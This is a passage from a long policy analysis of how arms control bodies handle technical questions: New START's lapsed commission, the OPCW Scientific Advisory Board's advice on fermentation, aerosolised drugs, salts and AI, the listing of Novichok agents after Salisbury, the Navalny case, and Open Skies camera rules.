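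The Deep Cuts Commission considers this a break with the practice, dating to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in the 1970s, of keeping arms control separate from other disputes. It also faults Washington for halting a separate dialogue on strategic stability immediately after the invasion, a decision the United States tried to reverse in June 2023. Russia rejected the American offer in writing that December, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*.

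### The limits without the commission

Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits, but it stopped sending data and notifications. The two sides had exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year on the status and movement of their weapons, and more than 25,000 in all by February 2023. The United States withheld its own data update in March. In June, the State Department announced in *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) that the United States would also withhold notifications and telemetry and refuse Russian inspections.

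The telemetry exchange depended most directly on the commission, because neither side had to give the other any data without a yearly BCC decision on the number of launches. Agreement Number 2 still specified when to start and stop recording a launch, but the parties were no longer exchanging recordings.

The loss of inspections mattered most for the warhead limit. Analysts can count silos and submarines fairly well from satellite images, but not the warheads inside a missile. In the last data exchange, in September 2022, the United States declared 1,420 warheads and Russia declared 1,549, one below the limit, so two extra warheads on a single Russian missile would have put Russia in violation.

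According to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024, American officials were highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits that year, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the time. They had raised their concern with Russia several times. As recently as that December, Russia had repeated that it intended to respect the limits but declined to discuss the matter or provide information. The report also notes that inspections and data updates would have helped but would not have removed all doubt about the exact number.

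In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia claims US 'ignored' offers to extend nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) quotes the Russian foreign ministry's complaint on 4 February that Washington had not responded. The proposal covered only the limits, so reviving the BCC would have required a further agreement, and even then both governments might not have sent delegates.

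New START expired the next day, and the BCC lost its legal basis. Two older agreements did not depend on the treaty. Under one from 1988, the countries notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, and under another from 1989, they give notice of major strategic exercises. The United States said in June 2023 that it was still observing both, and Russia had promised to continue its launch notifications under the 1988 agreement. These notices reduce the risk that one side will mistake a test or an exercise for an attack. Russia can still pursue its complaint about the B-52Hs through ordinary diplomatic channels, and the United States can still ask about Poseidon, but without the BCC neither has a treaty right to a meeting about them.

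## How scientific advice reaches decisions under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The 25 experts on the Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) serve in a personal capacity, so the board does not depend on any one government. New START's commission, by contrast, could do nothing once Russia stopped attending. The SAB has kept working through years of bitter disputes at the OPCW over Syria and Ukraine. But its conclusions are not binding, so its advice takes effect only if others act on it.

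### The route from the Board to the Conference

The OPCW's permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, includes the inspectors and works under the Director-General. An Executive Council of 41 member states supervises the Secretariat. The Conference of the States Parties, open to all 193 members, normally meets once a year and takes the most important decisions.

Under Article VIII of the CWC, the Scientific Advisory Board exists to enable the Director-General to give scientific advice to the Conference, the Council and individual states. Governments nominate candidates, and the Director-General chooses among them. Members serve three-year terms and can serve twice, so the Board's membership changes quickly. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Thirty-Fifth Session* (2022), 13 members had joined since the previous in-person meeting three years earlier.

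*The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024) notes that members do this work alongside their regular jobs. When a subject needs more time than a session of a few days allows, the Board can recommend a temporary working group, which brings in outside experts for a fixed period. The Director-General decides whether to create it. In May 2024, for example, the Board recommended a group on artificial intelligence (AI). The Director-General told the Council in July that he agreed (OPCW, 2024), and the group began work on 1 January 2025.

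The Board can choose its own subjects, or the Director-General can ask it a question, as he did in 2018 about new nerve agents. The Director-General replies to the Board's reports in notes to the Council. In the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Seventeenth Session* (2012), for instance, he added his own comments and recommendations.

The Director-General can usually carry out advice about the Secretariat's own work if the budget allows. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at Its Twenty-Eighth Session* (2019) contains several recommendations of this kind, such as training staff in forensic procedures. But if the advice would change what states must declare or what they may do, the states have to decide. In the Council, this requires two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes. The Conference tries for consensus first. If it has none after 24 hours, it can decide by two-thirds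 of the states that vote yes or no.

| Stage | Who acts | How advice can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | The Board or the Director-General | Nobody asks the question, or nobody pays for a working group |
| Agreeing on advice | The Board | The members disagree or have too little evidence |
| Responding | The Director-General | He or she rejects the advice or takes up only part of it |
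| First decision by states | The Executive Council | No government proposes a text, or the text gets fewer than 28 votes |
| Final decision by states | The Conference | The text falls short of two-thirds |
| Carrying it out | The Secretariat and national governments | They lack money or staff, or a government ignores the decision |

The Board tries to find out what became of its advice. Its June 2019 agenda had items on the Director-General's response to its latest recommendations for a review conference, and on its recommendations to the Verification Division and the Inspectorate. There was no similar item on the Council or the Conference, although the more contentious advice tends to stall there.

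### Does fermentation count as synthesis?

The CWC requires states to declare many factories that make ordinary organic chemicals, because a government could convert some of them to make weapons. A site must be declared if it "produced by synthesis" more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals in the previous year. A lower threshold applies to chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Inspectors can then visit the larger sites. Of the 241 industrial inspections in 2019, 169 were at these "other chemical production facilities" (OPCW, 2021). The meaning of "synthesis" therefore helps decide which factories can receive the most common kind of industrial inspection.

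The negotiators mainly had conventional chemical plants in mind, but companies can now make many of the same products with enzymes or modified microbes. The Conference made clear in an early decision that making a scheduled chemical counts as production whatever the process, including a biological one. States did not settle the question for unscheduled chemicals. The Board took it up in its first years and saw no good scientific reason to treat chemical and biological processes differently. By 2015 it was advising that "synthesis" should cover any process designed to form a chemical substance.

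States discussed this advice for years but never adopted it. One difficulty is that ethanol is an organic chemical. A brewery that makes 10 million litres of beer a year at 5 percent alcohol produces 500,000 litres of ethanol, or nearly 400 tonnes, about twice the threshold. A biofuel plant making 100 million litres of ethanol would exceed it almost 400 times over. Read literally, the Board's advice would require governments to declare both, and inspectors could spend their time at distilleries.

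Governments could exempt ethanol and a few other bulk products, but they would have to agree on the list. They would also have to make political decisions about how many inspections a country's biotechnology industry should accept and who should pay for them. The Board seems to have been right about the science, but the states had a reasonable excuse for delay. That delay does more harm as more production moves to microbes, especially since the Biological Weapons Convention has neither inspectors nor a scientific board.

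### Aerosols that act on the brain

The Conference did act on the Board's advice about a group of chemicals that police might use. The CWC permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, which is why police can use tear gas. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding more than 800 people. Over 120 hostages died, most of them from the drugs. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, and the treaty was unclear about whether the exception covered it.

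Drugs like fentanyl act on the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord). A doctor can give a measured dose and watch the patient's breathing. With an aerosol, each person's dose depends roughly on the concentration in the air, how fast they breathe, and how long they are exposed. If the concentration is three times higher near a vent than in a far corner, and a frightened person breathes twice as fast as a calm one, a frightened person near the vent will inhale six times as much as a calm person in the corner over the same period. If the lethal dose is only five times the dose that makes someone unconscious, a release strong enough to knock out everyone will kill some of them. The margin is smaller still when the group includes children or people with weak lungs.

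The Board advised over many years that the known chemicals of this type could not be used safely as aerosols for law enforcement. By 2018 it considered the technical discussion exhausted. Its finding concerned pharmacology, however, and did not settle what "law enforcement" meant. Australia, Switzerland and the United States turned the finding into a draft decision, which the Council recommended in March 2021. In the draft, states declared their understanding that the aerosolised use of these chemicals is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

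On 1 December 2021 the Conference adopted it by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. The OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) lists 152 participating states, so about 24 did not vote. The Conference's rules exclude abstentions from the total, so the majority was 85 out of 95, or 89 percent. If abstentions had counted, 85 out of 128 would have been one vote short of two-thirds.

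Russia led the opponents, who objected that the Convention does not define a "central nervous system-acting chemical" and that the decision would change the treaty without using the amendment procedure. The first objection has some merit, since alcohol and caffeine also act on the brain. But the decision applied only to releasing such chemicals as aerosols for law enforcement, so the vague category did less harm than it would have in a general ban.

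The second objection is harder to dismiss. Supporters presented the decision as an interpretation of the convention. That is plausible, because the general-purpose criterion requires a chemical to suit its permitted purpose, and a drug that is likely to kill hostages is poorly suited to rescuing them. But in the International Law Commission's view, a conference decision counts as an agreed interpretation only so far as it expresses agreement in substance between the parties, and ten states voted against this one. Russia can therefore argue that the decision does not bind it, even though the vote met the Conference's rules. The decision still makes it much harder for a government to claim that a contrary reading is the normal one. In a two-country commission such as the SCC, Russia's objection would have prevented any decision.

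Director-General Fernando Arias told the Board in June 2022 that its advice on the subject had been valuable over the years, and asked for its updated thoughts. The Board can fairly take some of the credit for the vote, because supporters could point to a consistent finding by experts from many countries, which is more persuasive than a finding by one government's laboratory. But the vote came 19 years after the theatre siege, and the advice needed sponsors who were willing to seek a contested vote and win it.

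### The salts of scheduled chemicals

A recommendation about salts was less successful. Many toxic chemicals exist both in a free form and as salts, which are often easier to store and handle. Only some entries in the schedules explicitly mention the salts. The Schedule 1 entry for the nitrogen mustard HN-2, for example, does not mention the hydrochloride salt, which doctors have long used to treat certain cancers.

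In its early years the Board advised that states should treat a salt the same way as the free chemical. The two forms have different registry numbers, so they look like different substances on a customs form, but the Board thought the difference should not matter for the treaty. The question went to the states, which never turned the advice into a general rule.

The Board's advice could lapse without anyone refuting it or voting it down, and governments may have let it lapse for several reasons. Schedule 1 sets tight limits on how much of a chemical a country may hold and on shipping it abroad, and governments may not have wanted to apply these to a hospital medicine. They could have made an exception, but nobody seems to have cared enough to negotiate one. The gap in the rules on salts had caused no public disaster, whereas the fentanyl aerosol had killed more than a hundred people on live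 television. A government could also treat salts as scheduled under its own law without waiting for the others.

### Artificial intelligence in chemistry

The Board had followed the ingredients of modern AI for more than a decade before it set up a group on AI. The group's final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), traces this work back to 2012, when the Board noted the growth of databases of biologically active chemicals. In 2018 the Board recommended that the OPCW keep assessing AI and related fields. The Board held a workshop in June 2022, and in 2023 it recommended close monitoring of both the risks and the opportunities, which was easy to accept because it committed nobody to a new rule.

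The working group had one year to assess how AI affected the Convention's purpose and implementation. Its 15 members came from 14 countries. They covered six areas, including software that plans chemical syntheses, automated laboratories, data reliability, combining readings from several sensors, and training. They heard 26 presentations and concentrated on current and near-term technology.

They found that AI was already changing parts of chemistry that matter to the Convention. One example is retrosynthesis, in which a chemist starts with the desired molecule and works backwards, step by step, to available ingredients. Software can now suggest these synthesis routes and predict a molecule's toxicity. The OPCW could use these tools to anticipate threats that the schedules do not list, but someone could also use them to make a weapon with less time and expertise than before.

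Automated laboratories worried the group for a related reason. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and machines do the experiment. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses the results to choose the next experiment. Governments looking for a secret weapons programme have traditionally watched for people with the right skills and suspicious equipment. A person who rents time on someone else's machines may have neither. The group noted that these laboratories were still mostly in advanced research settings but were becoming cheaper to operate and easier to buy.

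The group made 16 recommendations, which fall under five headings.

| Area | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 2 | Regular assessments of AI; a closer watch on automated laboratories |
| Outreach | 4 | A list of companies that offer synthesis-planning software; a list of signs of misuse |
| Verification | 3 | AI to help process states' declarations, with experts checking the results |
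| The OPCW's own staff and training | 5 | Hiring AI specialists; a secure chatbot for inspectors |
| Help for member states | 2 | Training; partnerships between states with more and less AI expertise |

Nearly all of the recommendations are for the OPCW or its Secretariat to carry out. Only one, on partnerships, expressly asks member states to act, and none proposes changing the schedules or what states must declare. The recommendation on synthesis-planning software shows the limits of relying on the OPCW. The group wanted it to pay special attention to platforms that the public can use without verification. But the OPCW can only warn the companies about the risks and encourage them to be careful. Only governments could require them to check their customers.

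This restraint was deliberate. Hotchkiss and Mousannif (2026), the Board's secretary and the group's vice-chair, described the analysis as "policy-neutral" in their presentation *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* and left political considerations to the Director-General and the states. The United States had asked for something similar in October 2025, when Ambassador Shampaine's statement to the Council, *Emerging Technology*, expressed hope that AI could "remain an apolitical, technical topic at the OPCW".

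The states' response so far has been friendly but rather thin. At the Council's session in March 2026, the European Union welcomed the work in *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026). Britain went a little further that November. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* argued that the OPCW must anticipate changes in the risks from AI "rather than react to them", and that states should use the time before the 2028 review conference to prepare. Neither the Council nor the Conference appears to have adopted a decision on the recommendations by November 2026.

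Many of the recommendations do not need a vote, so the absence of one does not mean that the states have ignored them. But they do need money, for example to recruit data scientists or build a secure computer system. In its statement, Britain praised the revised 2027 budget for restoring 241 industrial inspections and funding work in Syria, but mentioned no new money for AI. The OPCW also had a new Director-General by the autumn of 2026, so the person who had commissioned the report was no longer there to push for it.

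The Council moved faster on biotoxins, poisons such as ricin that are made by living organisms. The Board had also run a working group on these. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, by October 2026 the Secretariat had drafted a decision to create a network of laboratories that could analyse them. By November the Council had agreed by consensus to strengthen this capacity. It helped that governments had a specific text to consider and that better laboratories did not threaten any country's industry.

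### Whether the Board should have more power

The best argument for keeping the Board purely advisory is that governments let it work. The AI group received money from the European Union and the United States and held its second meeting in Shanghai, at a Chinese centre for cooperation with the BRICS countries. The Board's four new members in June 2019 came from Iran, Nigeria, Chile and Austria. Governments would be unlikely to accept this mixture so calmly if the members could add a chemical to the schedules or open a country's factories to inspection. They would probably nominate people they could rely on to vote as they wished, and members would then sit in a personal capacity in name only.

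An advisory board can also publish its findings before governments debate them. The Board did not have to find out whether a majority would support its finding about aerosols, and it could say that fermentation was a form of synthesis without deciding whether breweries should be inspected.

Critics can reply that advisers' independence is of limited use if governments can shelve their advice without consequence. Governments left the advice on synthesis and salts unused for years, and none had to explain what was wrong with it. Experts may also learn to recommend what governments will accept. The AI group's 16 recommendations are sensible, but few of them would oblige a government to do anything, though this may simply reflect the group's mandate.

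Requiring the Council to answer the Board's recommendations would be a much better remedy than giving the Board a vote, which would endanger the independence that makes its advice worth having. The Director-General already responds to the Board's reports in writing, so everyone can see which recommendations he or she accepts. The Council could do the same within a fixed period, adopting each recommendation addressed to the states, rejecting it with reasons, or setting a date to return to it. Governments could still reject a recommendation to inspect microbial factories, but they would have to do so on the record.

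## Adding Novichok agents to the Convention's list of chemicals

The CWC has one procedure that requires the Executive Council to respond to a proposal by a fixed date. Only a member state can start it, and it applies to the treaty's annexes, which include the three schedules of chemicals. Member states first used it to change the schedules in 2019, when they added the Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union reportedly developed during the Cold War.

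### Two ways to change the Convention

Under *Article XV Amendments*, an ordinary amendment to the treaty is very hard to pass. Within 30 days of its circulation, at least a third of the member states must support considering it. At a special conference, a majority of all members, or 97 of 193, must then vote for it, and none may vote against it. Every state that voted yes must ratify the amendment before it takes effect.

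States can change the annexes through a simpler procedure if the change is only administrative or technical. The negotiators excluded a few subjects from this procedure, including the rules for challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another at short notice, but they included every change to the schedules. States therefore have much less reason to argue about whether adding a chemical affects substantive obligations, as New START's delegates might have done about a change to the Protocol. Adding a chemical plainly does affect those obligations, but states accepted this when they joined.

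The simplified procedure has six steps:

1. A state sends the proposed text and supporting information to the Director-General, who promptly passes them to the Council and all member states.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates its consequences for the treaty and circulates the results.
3. Within 90 days of receipt, the Council recommends that the states adopt or reject the proposal, and explains why.
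4. Each state then has 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands.
5. If any state objects, the Conference decides at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
6. The Director-General notifies the states of an approved change, which takes effect for all of them 180 days later unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses another period.

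If the first two deadlines run from the same day, an unopposed proposal can take effect in about 360 days (90 + 90 + 180). An objection can delay it until the next annual Conference but cannot defeat it. A state that loses the vote is still bound, even if it never ratifies the change. In their two-country commissions, Russia and the United States each had far more power to stop a change.

### What the Board knew before 2018

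The Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) had looked at the Novichok agents in 2011. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), Kelle, a former senior policy officer at the OPCW, writes that books and articles gave several conflicting chemical structures for the agents. The Board had no verifiable data on how toxic these chemicals were, or even on whether they were the ones Soviet scientists had allegedly studied. It therefore had little basis for advising states to list the agents.

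The published evidence had hardly improved by 2018. A notable exception was a 2016 paper in which scientists at a laboratory that works with the OPCW reported measurements of a related chemical. Some governments may well have known more, but the Board did not have that information.

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain told the Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either deliberately or because it had lost control of its own materials. It also accused Russia of failing for many years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s. Russia called the accusations unfounded. OPCW experts collected samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, though the OPCW did not call it a Novichok in its report.

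In April three countries suggested responding to the attack through the Convention's schedules of chemicals. Guatemala asked whether the attack might lead to a change under Article XV, and Italy wanted the Secretariat and the Board to work on the problem. Russia suggested that the Director-General draft a decision. Kelle notes that these governments did not fully understand that a member state had to make the formal proposal.

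The Director-General asked the Board for advice on 30 April, according to an OPCW presentation (2019). Two days later, he also asked governments what they knew (OPCW, *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents*, 2018). A second, ultimately fatal exposure to the Salisbury chemical occurred in nearby Amesbury on 30 June. The Board replied on 3 July (OPCW, *Scientific Advisory Board 2018*, 2019). It recommended that states consider whether to change the schedules, and that laboratories receive the data needed to recognise the new agents.

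### Two rival proposals

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed two families of chemicals that October, and Russia proposed five groups six weeks later. Both proposals covered the chemical used in Salisbury, according to *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019), a report for the CWC Coalition, a network of non-governmental groups. Russia also wanted to list some carbamates, a different kind of nerve agent, which Kelle traces to patents issued to the US Army in the 1980s. Russia may have proposed these partly in reply to the accusations against it.

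| Date | Event | Days since the Salisbury poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Poisoning in Salisbury | 0 |
| 12 April 2018 | The OPCW confirms the identity of the chemical | 39 |
| 30 April 2018 | The Director-General asks the Board for advice | 57 |
| 3 July 2018 | The Board recommends considering a change | 121 |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose two families | 226 |
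| 29 November 2018 | Russia proposes five groups | 270 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General evaluates the joint proposal | 285 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Council recommends the joint proposal | 316 |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council rejects the Russian proposal | 358 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia and Burundi object | 401 |
| 24 September 2019 | Russia drops its fifth group | 569 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts both proposals | 633 |
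| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies the states | 646 |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect | 826 |

The deadlines worked well. The Director-General evaluated the joint proposal in 59 of the 60 days allowed, and the Council made its recommendation on the ninetieth day, its deadline. Russia dissociated itself from the Council's consensus but did not block it.

The Council voted down the Russian proposal, largely because the Secretariat had found that one of its five groups of chemicals, the formaldoximes, did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Many delegations were content with the other four, but Russia had submitted all five as a package.

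On 9 April Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the Council's decision against the Russian proposal. If no state had objected to that decision, the Russian proposal would have lapsed in late May. Because of these objections, both proposals had to go to the Conference, which would not meet until November.

The two sides negotiated during the wait. Russia suggested merging everything into one amendment, but the sponsors of the joint proposal refused. In September, Russia dropped the fifth group from its own proposal. *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), in the Canada Treaty Series, contains the text of the two decisions and shows that the Conference adopted the Russian proposal in its modified form. Article XV does not provide for revised proposals, but the states did not make Russia start again.

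The Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. The decision took a few seconds and drew spontaneous applause, according to the CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). Later that week, the same states argued over the OPCW's budget, which included money for investigators to identify users of chemical weapons in Syria. McLeish records in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that the budget passed by 106 votes to 19, with 17 abstentions.

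Without Russia's objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect around 11 October 2019, so the objection delayed it by about eight months. The delay seems acceptable because the states got a wider list that Russia had helped to write, and no government could later say that the others had forced it through.

Sources disagree about when the changes took effect. Kelle gives 20 June 2020, but the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gives 7 June, which is 180 days after the notification. Canada's treaty series says the changes entered into force for Canada on 5 February 2021. Article XV does not allow for different national dates, so the Canadian date presumably reflects Canada's own legal steps.

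### What listing changed

The Convention's general-purpose criterion already banned the use of Novichok agents as weapons. Listing them made them subject to the rules for declarations and inspections, which are strictest for Schedule 1 chemicals, according to Costanzi Research, a chemist's website.

An American laboratory that makes 150 grams of one of these agents each year to test antidotes must now file an annual declaration and accept OPCW inspections, because the American threshold is 100 grams a year for all Schedule 1 chemicals together. Before June 2020, it did not have to declare the agent as a Schedule 1 chemical. The US government must also notify the OPCW before the laboratory sends a sample to a laboratory in another member state, and the laboratory cannot export any to a country outside the Convention. These rules are in *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations and the Export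 Administration Regulations* (2021), a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

Kelle points out that a broad entry in Schedule 2 already covered some chemicals in the new families, so listing them in Schedule 1 only moved them to stricter rules.

The Convention did not explain what states had to declare after a change to the schedules, so the Secretariat worked this out from the existing rules for Schedule 1. It decided that a facility already working with the newly listed chemicals could continue. If the work was to continue in 2021, the government had to declare it by 2 October 2020. The report on past activities, due in March 2021, had to cover only the part of 2020 after 7 June. Governments had to declare a new facility at least 180 days before it began operating. Without this guidance, governments might have applied the change inconsistently.

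Countries also had to update their national laws. The US government issued its rule on 7 January 2021, seven months after the change took effect internationally. The Senate did not have to vote on the new entries, but a condition it had attached to the Convention in 1997 required the executive branch to report to the Foreign Relations Committee on how a proposed addition would affect American industry. The Commerce Department asked companies about the effect in August 2019 and received no comments. It believed that very few, if any, commercial facilities in the country made the chemicals.

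Listing the Novichok agents hardly affected lawful business, unlike inspecting distilleries, and no government was defending a right to use the agents. This probably helps explain why the states could agree on them after failing for years to settle the status of fermentation.

Listing also helped investigators. The OPCW has since added data on several of the new chemicals to the database that its laboratories use to identify samples, as the Board had recommended. But a government with a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to declare it just because its chemicals had been listed.

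### The agent used on Navalny

On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight within Russia. He was later taken to Germany, which asked the OPCW for help. In October the OPCW reported that his samples contained a nerve agent related to the newly listed ones but not on any schedule. According to Kelle, its structure combined features of two of the new entries.

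The drafters had tried to make the list broad. An entry can name a single chemical or define a family by fixing the core of a molecule and letting the parts around it vary. Kelle calculates that one such definition can cover about 300 billion possible chemicals, not including variants with rings. Two of the variable parts can each take 880 forms, and another pair can take 386,760 combinations (880 × 880 × 386,760).

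Of the four new entries, two define families of chemicals, one covers carbamates, and one names a single chemical. The agent used to poison Navalny shared features with one of the families and with the single chemical but matched neither. Kelle concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete". Even an unopposed proposal needs about a year to take effect, and a chemist can probably modify a molecule much sooner.

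Longer lists of families of chemicals would also be harder to use. A chemist can compare a molecule with the definition of a family, but the customs officers and other officials who apply the rules often cannot. Kelle thinks software could help, but someone would have to develop tools that non-chemists can use, and the states would have to agree to accept them.

The gap in the list probably made little difference to Navalny. Whoever poisoned him was already breaking the Convention's ban and would not have declared the agent even if it had been on Schedule 1. The gap matters more for routine oversight, because a laboratory that makes an unlisted relative of a Novichok does not have to report it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

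### The disputes that remained

Kelle describes the agreement to change the schedules as a "temporary island of cooperation in a sea of political gridlock". Kelle also calls the change a "technical fix" and asks whether it solved the Convention's compliance problems or only hid them for a while. The new entries did not settle Britain's accusations that Russia was involved in the Salisbury attack and had concealed an old weapons programme.

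The change was possible because it was limited. Under the procedure, states had to decide only whether certain chemicals met the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia could therefore agree to list the Salisbury chemical while denying any involvement in the attack. The official texts also made agreement easier by not calling the chemicals Novichoks. If the states had first had to agree on who was responsible for the attack, they would almost certainly not have reached agreement yet.

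The Navalny case stalled in the same way. Russia at first proposed an OPCW visit to help clarify what had happened. The visit never took place, although the Director-General repeatedly said a team was ready. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states used the Convention's clarification procedure to put four questions to Russia. Russia replied two days later with a long collection of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not answer them. It accused Britain, France, Germany and Sweden of misusing the Convention for political ends. In November, 55 states repeated the request.

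Kelle suggests that the states should reaffirm that the general-purpose criterion covers more than war between countries. The negotiators of the 1980s were mainly thinking of armies, and he worries that repeated assassinations could weaken the ban more broadly. As a precedent, he cites the working group on terrorism that the Council quickly set up after the attacks of September 2001, although the Convention does not mention terrorists. A statement on assassination would make the rule harder to dispute, but it probably would not have changed Russia's answers, since Russia already denied breaking the rule.

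The states had a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, but had not used it in the Navalny case by the time Kelle wrote. He doubted that an inspection could show who had poisoned Navalny, and was certain that it would divide the members further.

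## Two comparisons: digital cameras under Open Skies and biological weapons without a scientific board

Like the states that listed the Novichok agents, the parties to the Open Skies Treaty kept their questions about new technology narrow for years. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have instead tried to settle the question of how to review science along with much larger disputes.

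### A limit of 30 centimetres

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) let its members, eventually 34 states in Europe, North America and the former Soviet Union, fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. Each state had a yearly quota of flights and had to make its images available to the others.

A government that lets a foreign aircraft photograph its bases wants to know how much the pictures will reveal. Article IV of the Open Skies Treaty therefore allowed only four kinds of sensor and limited the detail each could record. A camera's ground resolution, the smallest distance between two objects at which an observer can tell them apart, could be no better than 30 centimetres. Every sensor also had to be commercially available to all members, so no state could bring secret equipment.

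A camera records less detail the higher it flies, so each one had a minimum height at which it just met the limit. For a digital camera, the basic relationship is:

ground covered by one pixel = height × pixel size ÷ focal length

At an altitude of 3,000 metres, a camera with pixels 6 micrometres wide and a focal length of 120 millimetres would cover 15 centimetres of ground per pixel. An analyst needs roughly two pixels to separate neighbouring objects, so the resolution would be about 30 centimetres. That is the treaty's limit, so the camera could not be used any lower. A newer model with the same focal length and pixels half as wide would have to stay at or above 6,000 metres.

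The treaty left the exact methods to the Open Skies Consultative Commission, whose members worked by consensus. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the commission adopted its method for calculating a film camera's minimum height in June 1992. The commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) dealt with flight altitude, which pilots measure from sea level. Over ground 400 metres above sea level, the first imaginary camera would have to be flown at an altitude of at least 3,400 metres.

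| Sensor | Finest detail allowed | How the commission updated its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | 30 cm | No change to the limit; states began to replace film |
| Video cameras, later including digital aerial cameras | 30 cm | Revised Decision 14 in May 2010 |
| Infrared devices | 50 cm | Revised Decision 15 in 2007 |
| Imaging radar | 3 m | Began revising Decision 7 in May 2010 |

### Replacing film

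In 2005 Open Skies members were still using black-and-white film and camera technology from the 1960s. The commission's Sensor Working Group had been inactive for more than seven years, according to the *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, 2010). The group resumed work in February 2005, partly because the commission's decisions on video cameras, infrared devices and recording media were due to expire at the end of the year. By then it had finished only the recording rules and a common format for exchanging digital images. The camera rules took until 2010.

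The delegates usually tested a procedure before writing it into a decision. During infrared trials in Turkey, a conversation with a Polish professor, Wieslav Debski, led to a new kind of heated test target that cost a tenth as much as the old one. In 2008 the group spent a week questioning seven camera manufacturers. The United States then flew several digital cameras over a test target at an air base in Ohio and gave the data to the whole group. The next year, delegates practised judging digital images at a workshop in Vienna.

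The commission adopted the revised Decision 14 in May 2010. The decision applied the rules for video cameras, an existing treaty category, to digital aerial cameras, so members did not have to create a new category. Members could now take colour pictures, but the ground resolution limit stayed at 30 centimetres.

Digital images created one new problem, because software can sharpen a picture after the flight. Teledyne Imaging, an equipment maker, reports that some in the US Air Force worried that processing might sharpen images beyond the resolution limit. The commission adopted a separate decision on image processing a few weeks after the one on cameras.

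All the members had a reason to agree, since Kodak had announced that two of the three film types it made for Open Skies would no longer be available. But the commission could only permit digital cameras, not pay for them. *Transition to the Digital Future* (Simmons, 2010), a briefing by the working group's American chair, said that most members had no definite plans to switch, mainly because of the cost. The United States was slow too. The estimated completion date for one of its upgrade programmes slipped to February 2021, by which time it had left the treaty, according to The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet*.

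### The Russian aircraft of 2018

A state could not use a new sensor on treaty flights until all members had certified it. The state submitted technical data, and experts from the other states then inspected the aircraft and its equipment. SC Magazine quotes the State Department as saying the process took 120 days. Once certified, the aircraft could fly over any member's territory, according to UNIAN's *U.S. to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor*.

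Russia had a digital camera certified on an An-30 aircraft in 2014 and applied to certify one on a larger Tu-154 in 2016. That March, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, told Congress that digital techniques would give Russia "a significant advantage" in studying American bases, ports and infrastructure. Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* called his statement surprising, because the members had discussed the change for a decade and the United States was developing its own digital sensors.

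Stewart's point was valid but limited. The resolution limit did not restrict how much ground a camera covered or how easily analysts could process the results. If the newer imaginary camera has the same field of view as the older one, it photographs a strip twice as wide from 6,000 metres, in the same detail. But every member could buy such a camera, and the treaty separately limited how far to each side it could photograph.

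In September 2018, 72 experts from 23 states examined a third Russian aircraft, the Tu-214ON, at an airfield near Moscow, TASS reported. Twenty-two states certified it. The American delegation refused to sign on 11 September and gave no reason, according to a Russian military newspaper cited in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018). The commission had procedures for resolving disagreements during a certification, but they were of little use when one side would not explain its objection.

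A week later Andrea Thompson of the State Department told senators that the United States had needed to consult more technical experts. She did not explain why it had not done so earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*. The United States reversed its position the next day and signed at the commission's meeting on 24 September, 13 days after refusing.

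The camera was probably not the main problem. The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* (2018) links the U.S. refusal to growing hostility in Congress, where members complained about both Russia's new sensors and its restrictions on American flights.

### Why the commission could not keep the two countries in

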